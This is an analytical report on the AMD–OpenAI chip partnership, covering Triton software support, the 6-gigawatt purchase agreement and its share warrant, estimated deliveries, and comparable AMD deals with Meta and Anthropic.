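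Later releases of Triton added support for new AMD chips closer to their launch. Version 3.5, from October 2025, added broad support for the MI350 series four months after AMD launched it. Its release notes list contributing engineers from OpenAI, AMD, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and Google. Version 3.6, from January 2026, introduced support for a chip code-named gfx1250, which Shan and colleagues identify as the MI455X. Triton's notes label it "RDNA4", the name of a family of AMD graphics chips, but the features they describe include the Tensor Data Mover. Developers were therefore adding public support for the MI455X six months before its launch.

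AMD had settled the chip's main features long before then. Triton's developers were adapting the language to the hardware, and the release notes contain no sign that AMD changed the design to suit Triton.

Gluon, OpenAI's newer language, has a similar history. *AMD GPU support in Triton Gluon framework*, a developer's blog post, notes that Gluon initially focused on Nvidia and that AMD support came later. Version 3.6 of Triton let Gluon programmers control the Tensor Data Mover directly. AMD describes Gluon as a more hardware-aware language that gives engineers greater control over how software uses the GPU. At the July 2026 launch, OpenAI's Philippe Tillet, who created Triton, said OpenAI uses Triton for research, where it needs to try ideas quickly, and Gluon where performance matters most, such as inference.

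The work on Triton also helps AMD's other customers, who can use the same compiler. OpenAI still has some control because it maintains Triton. ByteDance built an extension to Triton that overlaps calculation with communication between GPUs. AMD took an interest in it, but Chen and colleagues were unsure whether OpenAI would accept it into the main project.

The companies also worked together on OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. AMD supported them on the MI300X and MI355X from the day they were released, according to its *Day 0 Developer Guide*. OpenAI's models seem to have remained a priority. Shan and colleagues examined early MI455X support in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and found that it covered four models but included dedicated performance work only for gpt-oss.

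Public software for the MI455X was still unfinished at launch. Its instructions are completely different from the MI355X's, so AMD had to rewrite and retest many kernels. Shan and colleagues found that basic PyTorch support had arrived only in mid-July and depended on an unreleased version of ROCm. They also found no working public software for spreading a model's "experts", the parts it switches between for different tokens, across many MI455X chips. Running such models is one of the main reasons to buy a 72-chip rack. OpenAI may have been ahead, since it had been preparing its own software on Helios for months, but that code is private.

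## What the 6-gigawatt agreement and other labs' deals show

AMD and OpenAI signed two linked contracts on 5 October 2025 and announced them the next morning. In the first, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several generations, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450. The second was a warrant that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. These contracts are better evidence than remarks on stage because breaking them has legal consequences.

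### What OpenAI has to buy

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, describes a binding commitment by OpenAI to buy only the first of the six gigawatts. It mentions the other five as purchases that would earn OpenAI more AMD shares. AMD did not attach the purchase agreement, so OpenAI may have other, undisclosed obligations.

OpenAI does not have to buy the chips itself, because purchases by its affiliates and approved third parties also count towards the 6 gigawatts. This suits OpenAI, which rents much of its computing power, since a cloud provider could buy the racks and OpenAI could still earn the shares.

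### How OpenAI earns the shares

The warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares vests in tranches, each of which depends on both purchases and AMD's share price. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers the initial gigawatt of MI450 chips. OpenAI gets all the shares only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. The share-price targets rise to $600 for the final tranche. AMD also mentions "stock performance thresholds" but doesn't define them.

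Even after the shares vest, OpenAI must meet "certain other technical and commercial conditions" before it can buy them. In their joint announcement, AMD (2025) and OpenAI described milestones that OpenAI had to achieve "to enable AMD deployments at scale". These sound more like preparing software and data centres than designing chips. OpenAI loses the chance to buy any shares it has not become entitled to buy by 5 October 2030, or sooner if AMD ends the purchase agreement for cause.

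AMD removed the vesting schedule and exercise conditions from *Exhibit 4.1*, the public copy of the warrant. Outsiders therefore do not know how many shares are in each tranche, what the lower price targets are, or what technical work OpenAI has to do.

At one cent a share, OpenAI would pay a nominal $1.6 million for all 160 million shares. Instead of paying cash, it could give up some of the shares, about 2,700 if the stock were at $600.

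Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* put the warrant at almost a tenth of AMD's outstanding stock. AMD (2026) reported an average of 1,632 million shares for the second quarter of 2026. If OpenAI bought all 160 million shares under the warrant and AMD issued no others, OpenAI would own about 8.9% of the enlarged company. OpenAI gets votes only for shares it buys, not for holding the warrant. So the warrant gives it a financial interest in AMD's chips but no formal say in their design.

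### What the shares could be worth

At $600 each, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis's Shan and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that the warrant could amount to a rebate of up to about 105% of the purchase price. If $96 billion is 105% of what OpenAI pays, the chips would cost about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI would in effect recover the full price plus about $5 billion.

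This is close to a best case for OpenAI. It would have to buy all 6 gigawatts, meet the undisclosed conditions and keep its shares until they reached $600. If it sold half of them earlier at $400 to help pay for the chips, it would receive $32 billion for those and $48 billion for the rest. The total of $80 billion would be about 88% of the estimated purchase price. However, the shares could also end up worth more than the $600 target.

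The rebate also costs AMD less cash than a cash discount of the same percentage would, because OpenAI still has to pay for the chips and AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the warrant through smaller stakes in the company. They would probably not mind much if the share price reached $600, which would value AMD at more than $1 trillion. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expected the partnership to bring in tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

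AMD's share price fell almost 9% to $448.31 on the morning of December 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). It would have to rise by about a third to reach the final target of $600. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8%* (2026) linked the day's fall to a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue target for the fourth quarter. Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron also fell by nearly 8%, so AMD's tie to OpenAI was at most part of the reason.

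Still, the episode points to a weakness in paying a customer with shares. If OpenAI runs short of money, investors will expect it to buy fewer AMD chips, and AMD's shares are likely to fall. The warrant would then lose value just when OpenAI most needed help paying for the chips.

### How much AMD has delivered

OpenAI and four other customers had their first Helios racks running by early November 2026, slightly ahead of OpenAI's schedule. The early start may not mean much, since AMD CEO Lisa Su did not say how many racks were running. In July, AMD wrote that OpenAI expected its deployments to speed up throughout 2027.

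Shan and colleagues warned in July that production would increase slowly. AMD sounded more confident in November but did not really contradict them. In Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call, Su describes production of the MI450 series and Helios as still at an early stage. AMD's managers also acknowledged that demand exceeded supply and said they were trying to get more wafers, memory and packaging.

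AMD's revenue gives a rough upper limit on deliveries. Its data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. AMD did not expect AI chips to overtake server processors there until the fourth quarter, so AI chips must have brought in less than half, or under $4.25 billion. At $15 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than 0.3 gigawatts across all of AMD's customers, including older chips.

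The fourth quarter was unlikely to make up the difference. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion. If its other businesses again brought in $4.8 billion and server processors did no worse than in the third quarter, AI chips would bring in less than $8 billion. AI chip revenue over the two quarters would then be about $12 billion, enough for roughly 0.8 gigawatts. Even at a much lower price of $10 billion per gigawatt, that would buy only 1.2 gigawatts, spread over at least five customers.

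OpenAI had therefore very probably not received its first full gigawatt by early December 2026, and the first tranche of its warrant had not vested. Companies can record charges for customer warrants before any shares vest, so the large non-cash charges that Eastmoney reported in AMD's accounts don't show that OpenAI's warrant had vested. Later in November, AMD registered up to 336.9 million shares for possible resale, most of them linked to warrants and acquisitions, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). The registration doesn't show vesting either, because it covers shares that AMD may issue in future as well as existing ones.

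To earn the whole warrant, OpenAI will have to take nearly all of the 6 gigawatts in less than four years. That is more than 1.5 gigawatts a year, much faster than its pace so far. Kovar reported that AMD and its customers planned to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, for all buyers combined.

### What the agreement shows about the earlier input

OpenAI committed to buying a gigawatt of MI450 chips about four months before AMD told investors that customers would soon receive samples. A buyer spending billions of dollars on an unfinished chip would want to know a lot about it, and a company that had discussed its requirements with AMD for years would be well placed to judge it. The purchase is therefore consistent with OpenAI having been an early design partner.

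But the warrant could also explain the order. If the value of the shares could cover most or all of the cost of the chips, OpenAI had a strong reason to buy them even if they were only a moderately good fit. It could run less demanding work on them and keep the hardest jobs for Nvidia's chips. A large order at full price would have been much better evidence that OpenAI thought the design suited its needs.

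The contracts also contain no sign that AMD was paying for design advice. AMD and OpenAI describe the warrant in its first paragraph as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the purchase agreement and an incentive to make substantial purchases. In a later tax clause, they agree to treat it as a sales discount, not as payment for services.

The tax clause is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI might have owed income tax on the shares if it had received them as payment for services. Both companies therefore had a reason to describe the shares differently. They could also have covered engineering advice in the unpublished purchase agreement. The warrant's stated purpose is stronger evidence because it matches the vesting terms. OpenAI earns shares as AMD sells chips, and none of the published conditions mentions OpenAI's part in designing those chips.

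The agreement formalised the exchange of advice about later products, and the warrant gave OpenAI a reason to make its advice useful. Once OpenAI has earned all 160 million shares, each $10 rise in AMD's share price would be worth $1.6 billion to it. It would also gain when AMD sold chips to OpenAI's rivals. This warrant gave OpenAI no such incentive when AMD was deciding the MI450's architecture.

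### Meta's and Anthropic's deals

Meta received almost the same terms four and a half months later. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026), dated 23 February, lets Meta buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each. Vesting again starts with the first gigawatt and ends at 6 gigawatts and a share price of $600, according to the terms reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a corporate-data firm. Meta must also meet technical and commercial conditions.

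| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Maximum size | 6 GW | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| First chips | MI450 series | Custom MI450-based chip | MI455X |
| Investment | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

The near-identical warrants suggest that AMD set their size by the number of gigawatts rather than by what each customer had contributed to the design. Meta had a clearer influence on the hardware than OpenAI did, since AMD (2026) planned to supply Meta's first gigawatt with the smaller custom version of the chip. If AMD had been paying for design work, the two companies would have earned the same number of shares only by coincidence.

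Together the two warrants cover 320 million shares. If both customers earned all their shares, each would own about 8% of AMD, assuming the share count didn't otherwise change. OpenAI would then have the same stake as another large customer, which might have different ideas about what AMD should build next.

Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X chips, and AMD is to invest up to $5 billion in the lab, whereas OpenAI's deal lets OpenAI acquire a stake in AMD. AMD's investment would come to $2.5 billion per gigawatt if both reach their limits. This is not directly comparable with OpenAI's potential $16 billion per gigawatt, because AMD gets a stake in Anthropic for its money but issues OpenAI's warrants in return for orders.

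Anthropic signed its deal with AMD when the chip was already in production, too late to influence its design. Its engineering work with AMD is mostly on software. The companies plan to use Claude to tune workloads for AMD's GPUs and speed up ROCm development, and AMD's engineers will use Claude widely. A lab can evidently become a major customer for the MI455X and a useful engineering partner without having advised AMD on the chip.

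### Working on the next chips

By November 2026 AMD was seeking advice from several labs. In Eastmoney's translation, Su said AMD was working closely with multiple frontier labs, which she did not name, to optimise the MI500 for deployments of several gigawatts. The MI500 is due in 2027, so the labs could probably influence little beyond its software, the rack and how AMD configures the chip.

OpenAI has also begun to do design work on AMD's circuits, which goes beyond advising on requirements. Neither company had described such work for the MI450. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026), OpenAI reported on 18 November that AI-generated revisions had improved circuit designs for AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14%. That figure is the best result, not the gain for a whole chip. The MI455X was already shipping in volume, so AMD could use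 the revisions only in later silicon.

AMD is also buying some of the knowledge it would otherwise have to get from customers. It agreed to acquire World Labs, which develops AI models of physical space, and to make its co-founder Fei-Fei Li AMD's chief scientist. Su expected Li's team to help AMD better understand how advanced models are changing and to help shape its future hardware. An in-house lab can help AMD decide which customer requests are likely to be useful to everyone, though it cannot tell AMD what OpenAI plans to run in three years.

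Another AMD acquisition, Taalas, addresses a need that Brockman described in January. Taalas makes specialised chips for inference with very short delays, and AMD plans to use its technology across its products. AMD is also working with the chipmaker Cerebras to combine Cerebras's fast-responding systems with Helios racks, which are better at high total output. AMD did not attribute either move to OpenAI, and many AI companies need both fast responses and high total output.

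### Why OpenAI also has its own chip

With the custom chips it designed with Broadcom, OpenAI can leave out features that other customers want and keep its plans from those customers' suppliers. It also avoids paying to improve a chip that its competitors can then buy. But it must cover the design cost alone. If a chip and its software cost $2 billion to develop, that adds $20,000 per chip if OpenAI uses 100,000 of them, but only $1,000 if it uses two million. OpenAI plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips, which makes it one of the few companies large enough to keep the development cost per chip small.

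The greater risk is that OpenAI's needs will change before a custom chip is ready. If OpenAI orders a chip for one type of model and then develops another, it may have no one else to sell the chip to. With AMD, it can buy fewer of one generation and wait for the next, at least after the first gigawatt. AMD's managers said customers weigh cost, flexibility and the time needed to get a system running when choosing between custom chips and GPUs. This may help explain the request for flexibility that Su recalled in June 2025. OpenAI can use its own chips for work it expects to stay the same and AMD's for work that may change.

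OpenAI's orders from AMD strengthen its bargaining position with Broadcom as well as Nvidia. They do not fully protect it from shortages, because different accelerators often need the same kinds of memory and packaging.

Meta's version of the MI455X is a compromise between the two approaches. Meta gets a chip closer to its needs, and AMD can spread most of the development cost over other customers. But Meta can choose only among changes that AMD's design allows.

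AMD gains something from OpenAI's custom chip too. Kovar reported that OpenAI had chosen AMD's "Turin" central processors to run alongside its first custom accelerators. But the custom programme makes OpenAI a potential competitor to AMD for some of OpenAI's own orders. AMD has to decide how much to tell OpenAI about future GPUs, since OpenAI could use that knowledge to plan its own chips. OpenAI has to decide how much to tell AMD about its future models, since AMD also supplies Anthropic and Meta.
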